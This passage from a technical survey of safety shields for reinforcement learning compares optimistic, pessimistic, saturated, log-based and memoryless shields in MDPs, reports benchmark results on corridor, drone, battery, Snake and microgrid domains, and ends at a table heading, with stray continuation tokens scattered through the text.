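For the pessimistic shield, Q_max is 0.271 for the risky action and 0.19 for the safe one, and their average is 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. The shield requires at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the choice. If the agent also took the risky action in the second state, its total risk would be 0.2305, which is above ν.

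The next table extends the example to both states.

| Choice in the first state | Choice in the second state | Total risk without a shield | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | risky | 0.19 | allows both | allows both |
| risky | safe | 0.19 | allows both | blocks the first |
| risky | risky | 0.271 | blocks the second | blocks the first |
| risky with probability 0.5 | risky | 0.2305 | allows both | blocks the first |

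An agent that takes the safe action in the first state gains a safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. This exceeds the required 0.071, so the pessimistic shield allows any action in the second state. The shield blocks the policy in the second row even though its total risk is the same as the first row's.

The last row shows how the optimistic shield can fail. The run branches when the agent draws its first action. If it draws the risky one, the second choice brings the incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0855. If it draws the safe one, the second choice brings the incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. Both are below the margin of 0.1, so the shield allows the risky action on either branch. But the extra risk across both branches is 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305, so the total risk exceeds ν.

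In terms of the previous section, the optimistic shield gives each branch the largest possible allowance, as if every other branch had received only its minimum. In the coin example, both rooms get an allowance of 1, which is the one division that the extended model rules out. On the slippery grid, each move has only one outcome that is not a pit, so an agent that doesn't randomise has only one surviving path. For such an agent, the optimistic shield does keep the total risk within ν.

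### The guarantees that remain

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive. A policy's total extra risk is the sum of its extra risks over all branches. None of these is negative, so the share on a single path can't exceed the total. If a policy's total risk is at most ν, its incurred risk therefore stays within the margin on every path, and the shield never intervenes.

The pessimistic shield is strongly safe. If it allows a choice because the incurred safety is high enough, then the choices on that one path already keep the total risk within ν, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Otherwise, the agent takes only the safest actions, and its total risk is V_min(start), which is at most ν by assumption.

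Each shield also satisfies a weaker version of the property it lacks:

- **Weak safety:** for every run, there is a safe policy that would have made all the shielded choices in that run. The optimistic shield has this property.
- **Weak permissiveness:** if the shield changes a choice, there is an unsafe policy that would have made the same choices up to and including that one. The pessimistic shield has this property.

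Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to a court that presumes innocence and the pessimistic one to a court that presumes guilt. Weak safety applies to single runs, so it does not limit how often accidents happen. In the coin example, policy C always ends in disaster, but the optimistic shield allows it because each of its runs could have come from policy A or policy B. Still, weak safety rules out some behaviour that the δ-shields of Jansen and colleagues may allow.

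The pessimistic shield often allows very little. On the slippery grid, V_max is 1 in every cell where the agent can still turn round and walk into a pit. While the agent stays in such cells, its incurred safety is 0, however carefully it behaves. It gains safety only with the move that takes it to the goal, so until then the shield restricts it to actions without risk. In the coin example, the pessimistic shield stops the agent from choosing the fatal action in either room, even with a small probability, so the agent's total risk is 0 although the threshold is 0.5.

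Both shields are easy to run once the program has computed V_min or V_max. The program can store the sum so far and the probability of the path and update both after every move, so it doesn't have to go through the whole history at each step. When ν is 0, both shields become the shield that allows only the safest actions, and the strong guarantees again hold at the same time.

### Safe shields that cannot allow anything more

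In the coin example, the pessimistic shield is needlessly strict, because a designer could safely allow the fatal action in one of the rooms. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is strongly safe and no other strongly safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more.

The coin example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the fatal action with probability at most p in the left room and at most 1 − p in the right room. The highest possible risk is then 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so raising either limit would push the risk over the threshold. The shield with p = 1 allows policy A and blocks B, while the shield with p = 0 does the reverse. Neither shield is more permissive than the other, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

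An agent could set these same limits as its allowances for the two rooms in the previous section's model. In that model, the agent can divide the risk differently in each run. A saturated shield fixes the division in advance, so the agent doesn't have to announce anything.

Every saturated shield allows at least what the pessimistic shield allows and at most what the optimistic shield allows. The optimistic shield allows exactly the choices that at least one saturated shield allows, which in the coin example include the fatal action in both rooms. Heck and colleagues conjecture that the pessimistic shield allows exactly the choices that all saturated shields allow. This is true in the coin example, but they have not proved it in general.

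Every MDP has a saturated shield. This needs proof because there may be infinitely many histories and there are infinitely many ways to mix actions, so a designer could keep adding permissions without ever finishing. The proof takes a sequence of strongly safe shields, each more permissive than the last, and shows that their combination is also strongly safe. Otherwise, the combination would allow a policy whose risk exceeds ν within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many permissions matter in those steps, so one of the shields in the sequence would already contain all of them and would itself be unsafe.

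The existence proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding the shield. If the MDP has no loops, the number of paths is finite, the axiom is unnecessary, and linear programming can compute a saturated shield.

### Building a shield from logged behaviour

Since many saturated shields exist, Heck and colleagues let the agent's past behaviour decide which one to approach. Their "offline" construction starts from a log of histories and the choices that the agent proposed after them:

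1. Start with the shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log. Provisionally allow its choice after its history, together with the earlier choices that lead there.
3. Compute the total risk of the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is at most ν, and discard it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 works backwards from the ends of the logged histories. Beyond those points, the shield allows only the safest actions, so the risk there is V_min. At every earlier point, the program averages the risk over the possible outcomes of each permitted choice and keeps the highest average. The value at the start of the run is the worst total risk. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the log, the length of the longest history, and the numbers of actions and states.

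Suppose an agent in the three-state chain produced the following log, and ν is again 0.2.

| Logged choice | Worst total risk if the shield allows it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| first state: risky with probability 0.5 | 0.145 | keep |
| second state, after drawing the safe action: risky | 0.19 | keep |
| second state, after drawing the risky action: risky | 0.2305 | discard |

The optimistic shield would have allowed all three choices. The offline shield rejects the last one because the calculation covers both branches together.

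The result depends on the order of the log entries. If the third entry came before the second, the program would keep the third, because the worst risk would then be 0.1855, and discard the second. In the coin example, whichever fatal action comes first uses up the entire permitted risk. An agent's early experiments can therefore block choices that turn out to be useful later. To prevent this, Heck and colleagues suggest first passing the early entries through another shield that filters out choices that aren't worth their risk.

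The log can also lead to a compromise. If the agent takes the fatal action with probability 0.5 in each room, the worst risk is 0.25 after the first entry and 0.5 after the second, so the program keeps both values. These are the limits of the saturated shield with p = 0.5.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any finite log, the constructed shield makes the same decisions on the logged entries as some saturated shield. It still allows only the safest actions after histories that are not in the log. As the log grows, the construction approaches a saturated shield, but it may not reach one in finite time.

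A program can also make the shield more permissive without adding risk by allowing mixtures of choices it has already accepted after the same history. A mixture of two such choices is no riskier than the riskier of the two. The program can check whether a proposed choice is such a mixture by solving a small linear optimization problem.

### Updating the shield between episodes

An "online" shield collects its own log while the agent runs. In the first episode, it allows only the safest actions. The program records every choice the agent proposes, including the blocked ones. After the episode, the program runs the offline construction on these records and uses the enlarged shield in the next episode. The agent must therefore propose a risky choice in one episode before the shield can allow it in a later one.

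This procedure keeps the risk of each episode within ν because a single strongly safe shield is in force throughout the episode. In the coin example, suppose the coin lands left in the first episode and the agent proposes the fatal action. The shield blocks it, but from the second episode on allows the fatal action only on the left. If the coin had landed right first, the final shield would have allowed it only on the right, so which saturated shield the procedure approaches can depend on chance.

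Updating the shield at every step is unsafe, although it seems wasteful to block a choice that the program could approve immediately. Suppose the program starts with the safest actions and the agent follows policy C. If the coin lands left, the agent proposes the fatal action, the program calculates a worst total risk of 0.5, and the enlarged shield allows the action at once. If the coin lands right, the program starts from the same original shield, whose log contains nothing about the left room, so it again calculates 0.5 and allows the fatal action. The agent therefore takes the fatal action in either room, and its total risk is 1.

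Each shield in this procedure is strongly safe on its own. The procedure fails because the coin determines which shield applies, so the program divides the risk one way on the left and another way on the right. When the program waits until the end of the episode, it sets the division before the coin lands.

### Shields without memory

A log of complete histories grows quickly, and each entry applies only to an agent whose history matches it exactly, including the probabilities of its earlier choices. If an agent that used to take the risky action with probability 0.5 now takes it with probability 0.4, its later histories no longer match those in the log, and the shield falls back on the safest actions. This is likely to happen often while an agent is still learning.

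Heck and colleagues therefore also construct memoryless shields, which need less storage and take only the current state and the proposed choice as input. If such a shield allows a choice in a state, it does so however the agent got there. The construction is similar, except that the program has to analyse the whole MDP after adding each allowed choice, because the agent may return to the same state and make that choice again.

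These shields are strongly safe, unlike the memoryless shields in the section on action risks, such as those of Brorholt and colleagues. To keep the total risk within ν, a memoryless shield must account for every possible history, which makes it less permissive.

In the three-state chain with ν = 0.2, a memoryless shield doesn't record whether the agent has already taken a risk, so it must divide the permitted risk between the first two states in advance. It can allow the risky action with probability 1 in the first state and up to 0.12 in the second, or up to 0.57 in both.

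Loops can remove even this freedom. On the slippery grid, going west from the first ice cell is one of the safest actions in that cell, so the shield allows it. If a memoryless shield also allowed the agent to step onto the ice from the start cell, even as part of a mixed choice, the agent could keep stepping on and off until it fell into the pit. So for any ν below 1, a strongly safe memoryless shield must keep the agent off the ice. With ν = 0.2, a shield with memory can allow one walk straight across the ice.

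A sliding-window shield is a compromise that uses only the last n steps of the history. It prevents the agent from stepping straight back onto the ice. But if the agent waits on dry ground for n steps, the window no longer contains its earlier visits to the ice.

Memoryless shields resemble the older "multi-strategies" that Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. A multi-strategy is a controller that allows a set of actions in each state instead of prescribing one. In their example, a robot must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east first takes 5 if the robot then turns south. The multi-strategy therefore allows both directions at the start, but only south after the robot has gone east.

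To choose among the possible multi-strategies, the designer assigns a penalty to blocking each action, and a program looks for the multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. In the coin example, a higher penalty for blocking the fatal action on the left would make the program allow it there and block it on the right. The penalties therefore determine which actions are blocked, whereas in the method of Heck and colleagues this depends on the order of the log.

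Dräger and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the model. Their solver finds more and more permissive multi-strategies as it runs, so a designer can stop it early. The construction from a log avoids this optimisation because it only checks one addition at a time. No further logged choice fits within the resulting shield's limit, but adding the choices in a different order might have produced a shield that restricts the agent much less.

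## Eight shields compared on the same four models

The proofs in the previous section show which shields keep the total risk within ν. Heck and colleagues ran eight shields on the same four models to measure how much of an agent's behaviour each shield blocks in practice and how much computing it needs. Three of the shields come from earlier work: the one that allows only the safest actions, and the multiplicative and additive δ-shields, which limit the risk of each action. The other five are the optimistic, pessimistic, offline, online and memoryless shields of the previous section.

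### A corridor, two drone grids and a battery

The smallest model is the five-by-three corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Two larger models describe a drone that delivers packages on a grid with fixed obstacles, target cells and a zone where it can crash into other drones. The fourth describes a device that should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out.

The experiment used three agents for each model. The greedy agent pursues the model's reward and ignores safety. The timid agent learned from modified rewards that favour safe choices. The random agent picks each available action with equal probability. Their probabilities of failure without a shield are as follows.

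| Model | States | Greedy | Timid | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 5 × 3 | 15 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.733 |
| Battery | 797 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.131 |
| Small drone grid, 13 × 8 | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0.014 | 0.962 |
| Large drone grid, 21 × 15 | about 87,000 | 0.912 | 0.016 | about 1 |

The timid agent is no safer than the greedy one in the corridor, and in the battery model even the random agent is safer than the greedy one.

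The large drone grid has three times as many cells as the small one but 47 times as many states. The small grid has about 18 states per cell and the large one about 276, so each state must include more than the drone's position. The paper doesn't list the other variables, but they likely include the positions of other drones and the deliveries still to make.

The battery model is a variant of a standard problem called dynamic power management. Teaching material from PRISM (2015) describes the usual parts: a requester sends jobs, a queue holds them, and a device such as a disk drive processes them and can switch between power states. The paper does not define the bad state in its variant, so the paper alone does not justify reading the failure figures for this model as the probability of a flat battery. The bad state could be an empty battery, but in all four models some policy avoids the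 bad states with certainty. If the battery can only drain, that would require a device that can stop using power altogether. The bad state could also be a request lost because the queue is full, which an older PRISM power-management model counts. The source code and original logs are public in the *Artifact supplement for "Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs"* (2026).

### Failures and allowed choices

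The experiment used thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 in the other models. With four models, three agents and three thresholds, there are 36 results for each shield. Each result consists of the shielded agent's probability of reaching a bad state and the share of its choices that the shield allows during the first 50 steps. A choice that mixes several actions counts as allowed only if the shield leaves the whole mixture unchanged.

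The share of choices a shield leaves unchanged depends heavily on the agent and the model. The shield that allows only the safest actions leaves 98.1% of the timid agent's choices unchanged in the battery model, but only 2.0%, or one in 50, of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor. The greedy agent's first move probably passes, and then the shield blocks the same step over the slippery cells each time the agent proposes it, so a single disagreement can count 49 times.

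For most shields, Heck and colleagues calculated both numbers by model checking. For the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields, they ran three simulations of a million steps each and averaged the results. Model checking the optimistic shield would mean following every path on which the incurred risk is still below the limit, and the online shield changes after every episode. Each simulation contains at least 20,000 episodes of 50 steps, so its random error is small.

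However, the failure probabilities from the two methods seem to cover different lengths of time. In the battery model, the optimistic shield allows practically all of the greedy agent's choices, so the agent should fail as often as it does without a shield. Yet its failure probability is about 0.165 in simulation, while model checking gives 0.479 for the unshielded agent. The likely reason is that the simulations stop after 50 steps, while model checking covers more steps. The simulated shields therefore look safer than they are in models where failures tend to come late.

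The shares of allowed choices are easier to compare. In theory, the pessimistic shield allows everything that the safest-action shield allows, but in the simulations its share is sometimes lower, by up to 0.4 percentage points. Differences this small between a simulated and a model-checked share therefore mean little.

### Selected results

Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of choices allowed.

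| Model, agent and ν | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Offline shield | Memoryless shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0 and 2.0% | 0 and 2.0% | 0.100 and 20.2% | 0 and 2.0% |
| Corridor, random, 0.2 | 0 and 11.6% | 0 and 11.6% | 0.200 and 21.5% | 0 and 11.6% |
| Battery, greedy, 0.05 | 0 and 77.1% | 0.479 and 100% | 0.050 and 84.8% | 0.044 and 84.4% |
| Battery, random, 0.05 | 0 and 79.8% | 0.131 and 100% | 0.006 and 84.1% | 0.037 and 98.9% |
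| Small drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0 and 20.7% | 0.240 and 100% | 0.200 and 65.6% | 0.054 and 23.9% |
| Small drone grid, timid, 0.05 | 0 and 55.4% | 0.002 and 72.8% | 0.011 and 85.5% | 0 and 55.4% |
| Small drone grid, random, 0.2 | 0 and 72.2% | 0.052 and 83.9% | 0 and 72.2% | 0.027 and 81.2% |
| Large drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0 and 16.0% | 0.139 and 91.5% | 0.200 and 74.3% | 0 and 16.0% |

In the battery model, the greedy agent's small risks add up to a failure probability of 0.479 without a shield. The additive shield doesn't reduce this, even at ν = 0.01, because no single choice is risky enough for it to block. At ν = 0.05, the offline shield reduces the failure probability to 0.050 and still allows 84.8% of the choices. The safest-action shield allows 77.1%, so accepting some risk adds less than eight percentage points. Part of the drop in failures may come from the steps after the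 50th, when the offline shield allows only the safest actions because the log contains no histories longer than an episode.

The additive shield exceeds the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. Heck and colleagues observe that it often acts either like the safest-action shield or like no shield at all. On the small drone grid, for example, it allows 21.1% of the greedy agent's choices at ν = 0.05 and all of them at ν = 0.2. The paper does not give the value of δ, but δ presumably depended on the threshold, since the results change with ν. A designer who tuned δ separately for each model might get better results, but would have to check the total risk each time.

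The optimistic shield exceeds the threshold in 18 combinations, not counting two where the excess is at most 0.002. In the corridor, it lets the random agent fail with probability 0.73 even when ν is 0.05. A random agent spreads its behaviour over so many paths that the incurred risk on each stays small.

The pessimistic shield gives the same results as the safest-action shield in all 36 combinations, within simulation error. So does the multiplicative shield, because V_min is 0 at the start of every model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the multiplicative shield would perform where some risk is unavoidable.

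### When a shield without a guarantee does better

On the large drone grid at ν = 0.2, the additive shield allows 91.5% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 74.3% for the offline shield, and the agent fails less often. The additive shield cuts the agent's probability of failure from 0.912 without a shield to 0.139. On the small drone grid at the same threshold, it also keeps the timid and random agents within the limit and allows more of their choices than the offline shield does.

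Unlike the additive shield, the offline shield allows risk only after histories recorded in its log. Gaps in the log explain several of the offline shield's weaker results.

The timid agent on the small drone grid has a risk of 0.014 without a shield. At ν = 0.05, the offline construction accepts every choice in this agent's log, because a shield that allows them all permits nothing riskier than the agent itself. The finished shield still blocks 14.5% of the agent's choices, all of which must follow histories that are missing from the log. Only a longer log would reduce this blocking. Raising ν to 0.2 has no effect, and the table in the paper gives the same figures for both thresholds.

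This problem is worst for the random agent. An agent that chooses among four actions at random can produce about a million different sequences of ten actions, but a log of a million steps contains only about 20,000 episodes. On the small drone grid, the offline shield therefore allows the random agent no more than the safest-action shield does at any of the three thresholds.

A memoryless shield does not have this problem, because it ignores the history. In the battery model, it is more permissive than the offline shield in six of the nine combinations. The differences are largest for the random agent, with 98.9% against 84.1% at ν = 0.05 and 100% against 84.1% at ν = 0.2.

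On the large drone grid, however, the memoryless shield is no more permissive than the safest-action shield for any agent or threshold. Loops in the map probably prevent it from allowing riskier actions, as on the slippery grid. For the greedy agent on the small drone grid at ν = 0.2, memory raises the share of allowed choices from 23.9% to 65.6%.

The online shield starts without a log, yet its share of allowed choices is within five percentage points of the offline shield's in 35 of the 36 combinations. The exception is again the greedy agent on the small drone grid at ν = 0.2, where the online shield allows 53.8%. So a designer can deploy the online shield without first running an unshielded agent, and accepting its accidents, to fill a log.

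### How much data the offline shield needs

The offline shields in the table use a log of one million steps, but most of the improvement comes much earlier. At ν = 0.2, the share of allowed choices is close to its final value after about 40,000 steps, or 800 full episodes, in every case except the greedy agent on the small drone grid.

A share that has stopped rising may still be far from the best possible. In the battery model at ν = 0.2, the offline shield levels off at 84.1% for the random agent, although this agent is within the threshold and a shield could safely allow everything. On the small drone grid, the share for the random agent starts and ends at 72.2%, so it converges quickly only because the log never improved it.

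### Speed and memory

The tests of speed and memory used the greedy agent and ν = 0.2. The program is written in Python and ran on a single processor core. The speeds include the time spent simulating the environment, and the memory figures are the amounts each shield adds to the simulator's peak memory use. The ranges cover the four models.

| Shield | Decisions per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
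| Safest actions only | 2,200 to 2,900 | 1 to 11 MB |
| Multiplicative and additive | 2,200 to 3,000 | 1 to 14 MB |
| Optimistic | 1,500 to 2,400 | 2 to 10 MB |
| Pessimistic | 1,700 to 2,600 | 2 to 10 MB |
| Offline | 1,600 to 2,300 | 40 to 391 MB |
| Online | 700 to 1,800 | 72 to 432 MB |
| Memoryless | 1,200 to 2,500 | 27 to 194 MB |

All eight shields first need V_min or similar values, which took less than a second to compute for each model. The optimistic and pessimistic shields are almost as fast as the simplest ones. The offline and online shields take longer because they also check for mixtures of allowed choices, and the online shield is the slowest because it also updates itself. A decision still takes at most about 1.4 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a robot that picks a new cell every second.

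Longer episodes slow the online shield. On the small drone grid, it makes 2,200 decisions per second with episodes of 10 steps, 700 with 50 steps and 300 with 200 steps. It becomes somewhat faster as its log grows, from about 500 decisions per second with 63,000 logged steps to 800 with two million. This is because the agent proposes fewer blocked choices and the shield needs fewer updates.

Memory use depends more on the log than on the size of the model. The online shield needs 432 MB on the small drone grid but 99 MB on the large one, which has 47 times as many states. One possible reason is that the greedy agent almost always crashes on the large grid, so its log may contain fewer different histories. In the battery model, leaving out the history reduces memory use from 391 MB for the offline shield to 27 MB for the memoryless one.

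### Fixed agents in exactly known models

All the agents in the experiments had finished learning, and each offline shield was tested only on the agent that had produced its log. This is the easiest case for a shield that has to recognise exact histories, and the results may be worse for an agent that is still learning. The experiments also don't include, for example, a shield built from the timid agent's log and applied to the greedy agent.

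When the agent is fixed and the model is fully known, a designer can check whether the agent is safe without a shield, by using a model checker to calculate its total risk. Heck and colleagues obtained the unshielded values this way. Shields are more useful when the agent is unknown or may change. Their guarantee still holds for such agents, but the shares of allowed choices measured here may not.

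The experiments also test each shield on the same MDP from which the program built it, so the models match the environment perfectly. The experiments do not measure how much the risk would rise if the cells were more slippery than the model assumes. Heck and colleagues suggest combining their shields with methods that learn a model and give formal guarantees on its accuracy.

The results for permissiveness come from one greedy and one timid agent per model. Earlier experiments in this field often repeated the training several times, since two agents trained in the same way can behave quite differently. The paper does not report repeating the training, so small differences between shields may depend on the particular agents.

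The paper's tables leave out the shielded agents' reward, so it is unclear how many packages the drones delivered or how many requests the device served. A high share of allowed choices does not guarantee a high reward, because blocking one move at a narrow passage can keep a drone from ever reaching its target. The comparison also omits the risk allowances of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

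## How the test domains are enlarged and what the results can be compared on

Heck and colleagues ran all eight shields on the same models, so we can compare the shields' results directly. The other teams each chose their own test domains and made them harder in different ways. Some of these changes multiply the work of computing a shield, while others make the task far more dangerous but leave the computation almost unchanged.

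### More states, more supports or different probabilities

| Change to the domain | Number of states | Number of belief supports |
|---|---|---|
| larger grid | more | more |
| larger battery | more, if the level is part of the state | more, if the battery meter is also noisy |
| chargers in other places | same | about the same |
| higher slip probability | same | same |
| slips that carry the agent further | same | more |
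| another moving agent | many more | many more, if it can be out of sight |
| different behaviour of a moving agent | same, unless it depends on the past | same, unless new moves become possible |
| more frequent sensor errors | same | same |
| larger sensor errors | same | more |
| longer horizon | same | same |
| lower threshold | same | same |

A shield for ν = 0 stays the same when an already possible event becomes more likely, because only the probabilities change. Allowing a new event adds transitions and often belief supports. For example, if a slip can carry an agent with a noisy position sensor two cells instead of one, the agent has more cells to consider after each move.

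Moving the chargers leaves the number of states unchanged but can change the task considerably. Suppose a robot on a 20 by 20 grid has a battery of 20 units, and every move succeeds and uses one unit. The robot can then go at most 10 cells from its only charger and return. This range covers 66 cells, including the charger's own, if the charger is in a corner, and 219 if it is in one of the four middle cells.

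The horizon and the threshold are part of the specification, not the map. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the time to calculate all action risks is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, so doubling the horizon doubles the time. Lowering a positive threshold does not increase this time, because the program compares the same risks with a smaller number.

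### Counting the states of one grid

On an N by N grid, the robot can be in N² cells, a moving obstacle can also be in N² cells, and a battery with a capacity of E has E + 1 possible levels. If the level is part of the state, the model has

N² × N² × (E + 1) = N⁴ × (E + 1)

states, including those in which the robot and the obstacle collide. The table shows the count for N = 20 and E = 20.

| Model | States |
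|---|---|
| robot alone | 400 |
| robot with a battery | 8,400 |
| with an obstacle that circles a fixed loop of 12 cells | 100,800 |
| with an obstacle that can go anywhere | 3,360,000 |
| with two obstacles that can go anywhere | 1,344,000,000 |

With one free obstacle, doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of states by 16, while doubling the battery's capacity only about doubles it. A consumption MDP would remove the factor of 21 for the battery but not the factor of 400 for each free obstacle. An obstacle that follows a known loop adds a factor of only 12.

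*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, so adding a third free obstacle would give this small grid far more states than they can handle.

Limited sight can increase the count further. Suppose the robot knows its own position and charge, but its sensor only narrows the obstacle's position to a block of 3 by 3 cells. Each reading is then consistent with up to 2⁹ − 1 = 511 belief supports. A block of 5 by 5 cells raises this to 2²⁵ − 1, or about 34 million, without changing the number of states.

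### Checking only the next decision

Most of these states never occur in a given run. Online shielding therefore doesn't compute a shield for the whole model in advance. It waits until the agent is on its way to a decision and analyses only the situations that may arise there. (The "online shield" of Heck and colleagues is a different method, which updates a shield between episodes.)

The method suits agents that don't have to decide at every step. A robot in a corridor, for example, only has a choice when it reaches a crossing, and the program can use the time until then:

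1. When the robot enters a corridor, the program works out how many steps it needs to the next crossing.
2. It lists all the positions that other agents may reach in that time, with their probabilities.
3. From each of these situations, it follows every choice that the robot and the other agents could make over the next h steps.
4. For each exit from the crossing, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of an accident within those h steps, averaged over the situations in which the robot may arrive.
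5. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky.

The limit can be relative or absolute, as in the shields computed in advance.

The program can repeat the calculation if another agent makes a decision before the robot arrives. Suppose a forklift will enter the eastern corridor with probability 0.1, and a collision there would be unavoidable. The eastern exit has a risk of 0.1 until the forklift chooses its route, and a risk of 0 or 1 afterwards. A shield that still used 0.1 would be too strict if the forklift stayed out of the corridor and far too lax if it entered.

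The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the calculation isn't finished. It also works poorly if the agent has to choose a direction in every cell, as in most of the grids in the earlier sections. The program then has almost no time between decisions, and the number of possible futures grows much faster.

### Two snakes in a maze

Online shielding was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to make the other snake crash into it. The state must include the position of each snake's whole body, so a complete model would be very large.

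For each horizon from 10 to 29 steps, 200 calculations were timed on one map. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below one second, but the slowest took about three. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and the average exceeded ten seconds at close to 30 steps. Increasing the length of the snakes from 10 to 15 made little difference.

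Jansen and colleagues needed about five and a half hours to compute a shield with a ten-step horizon for their largest Pac-Man maze. At one second per decision, an online shield could make about 20,000 decisions in that time. The comparison is rough because the games and horizons differ. Computing a shield once may benefit an agent that plays millions of games on one map, but an agent that often moves to new maps would need a new shield for each.

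With a horizon of 15 steps, a shielded agent trained with a simple form of Q-learning never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on. An agent trained without a shield won 54 when given the same shield for the test.

Further experiments with deep neural networks tested what happens when the shield is removed. Shielded agents earned more reward during training, but without the shield, they generally crashed more often than agents that had never had one. Some of the shields also gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action, so that it could learn which actions were dangerous. The penalties greatly reduced crashes for an agent that concentrated on eating apples if the shield was strict, but they did not solve the problem for an agent that earned more by attacking the other snake. When the shield stayed on, all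 the agents performed about equally well.

### A charger beyond the lookahead

The crossroads experiment of Brorholt and colleagues showed that a finite lookahead can miss a mistake whose consequences come later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that uses up its battery before it reaches its destination. A shield should keep the drone out of any state from which it can no longer arrive, but such a state may look harmless for a long time.

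Suppose a robot has a battery of 40 units, every step uses one unit, and the only charger is at the western end of a long corridor. The robot starts at the charger and drives east. A shield looks 15 steps ahead and blocks actions that increase the risk of an empty battery.

| Distance from the charger | Units left | Can the robot return? | Danger visible within 15 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | yes | no |
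| 20 | 20 | yes, if it turns now | no |
| 21 | 19 | no | no |
| 26 | 14 | no | yes |

The shield should block the step from cell 20 to cell 21, but it allows the step because 19 units are enough for the rest of its horizon. It first detects a problem at cell 26. By then every action leads to an empty battery, so none is safer than the others and the shield has no basis for blocking any.

A horizon of 41 steps, one more than the battery's capacity, would reveal every position from which the robot can't reach a charger. But calculations in the Snake game already took more than ten seconds with horizons close to 30. Even 41 steps might not reveal a charger that the robot can't get away from, because recharging there delays the failure by up to another 40 steps.

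A designer could avoid this problem by first using the algorithm for consumption MDPs to calculate the minimum safe charge for every cell. The online shield can then treat any position with less charge as a bad state, so it only has to look one step ahead to protect the battery. It can use the rest of its lookahead to avoid collisions. This works only if other agents can't block the way to the charger for long, since the calculated levels don't include time spent waiting.

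### Batteries and generators in a remote village

A short lookahead is enough if the system can always recover within that time. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to shield the power supply of a village that is not connected to the main grid. The village has a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. The agent has to minimise fuel use and battery wear while matching supply to demand every minute.

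A model that lists every state is infeasible here. One rule limits each generator's average output over the last 48 hours of operation, so the state has to include 2,880 one-minute values per generator. Nekoei and colleagues instead divide the shield into six units, each responsible for one device or group of devices.

| Unit | Rules it enforces |
|---|---|
| wind turbine | none |
| battery (672 kWh) | charge between 10% and 90%, with a small reserve for emergencies |
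| each of the two generators | 3 minutes of warm-up and 5 of cool-down; at least 30 minutes of running time; normally 120 to 400 kW, with up to 440 kW in an emergency; average output at most 70% of 400 kW |
| both generators together | start and stop in a fixed order; run at the same percentage of their capacity |
| whole microgrid | supply equals demand |

The units form a hierarchy. The unit for the whole microgrid sends commands to the turbine, the battery and the unit for both generators, which sends commands to each generator. Before a higher unit gives a command, it simulates how the units below will respond, so it takes their rules into account. The agent decides how much power the battery should supply or absorb and whether to start a generator, stop one or leave both as they are, and the shield calculates everything else.

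Most of the rules need only a simple check, such as reducing a command that exceeds the battery's limit. The difficult case is when the agent switches off a generator just before demand rises, because cool-down and warm-up together can make it unavailable for eight minutes. The shield therefore simulates the next nine minutes before each command to the generators, assuming that it tries to start generators in every minute after the first.

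The shield simulates the command in two scenarios. In the first, demand rises and wind falls as fast as they ever have in the historical data, the battery discharges at full power, and the emergency reserves are available. In the second, demand and wind stay constant, but the reserves are not available. If either simulation shows a shortage, the shield replaces the command with the most similar one that avoids the shortage. For example, it may leave a generator running instead of stopping it.

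Nine minutes are enough, probably because two generators that each average 70% of 400 kW together supply 560 kW, while the highest demand in the data is 540 kW. Once both are running, they can supply the village indefinitely without wind or battery charge, whereas the robot in the corridor has no such backup.

### Less fuel without a shortage

Nekoei and colleagues tested the shield in a simulation with a year of real demand and wind data. They trained ten agents for each setting and tested them on 100 days, the first ten of each month from February to November. The shielded agents used 24% less fuel than a set of rules currently used in industry, with similar battery wear and no constraint violations.

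Much of the saving probably came from switching both generators off. The industrial rules always keep one running, at no less than 120 kW outside warm-up and cool-down. This uses at least 40 litres an hour by the model's fuel formula, even when the wind could supply the whole village.

With the shield, an agent that chose its commands at random also obeyed the constraints but performed poorly. To test the nine-minute simulation separately, the team trained agents without it and penalised them for shortages. These agents used more fuel and still caused some shortages. Another method, which adjusts the penalties during training, avoided shortages but also used more fuel than the shielded agents.

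Penalising the agent whenever the shield intervened made it too cautious, and it left the generators on for longer.

The shield needed less than 0.05 seconds for each one-minute step, including its simulations. The guarantee assumes that the simulation of the devices is accurate, that sensors report their exact state, and that demand and wind do not change faster than in the past. The test leaves out December and January, and the paper does not mention keeping the test days out of the training data. The 24% saving may therefore differ in another year or in midwinter.

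### The cases side by side

The table puts the theory and experiments of Heck and colleagues in one row and adds the two methods from this section.

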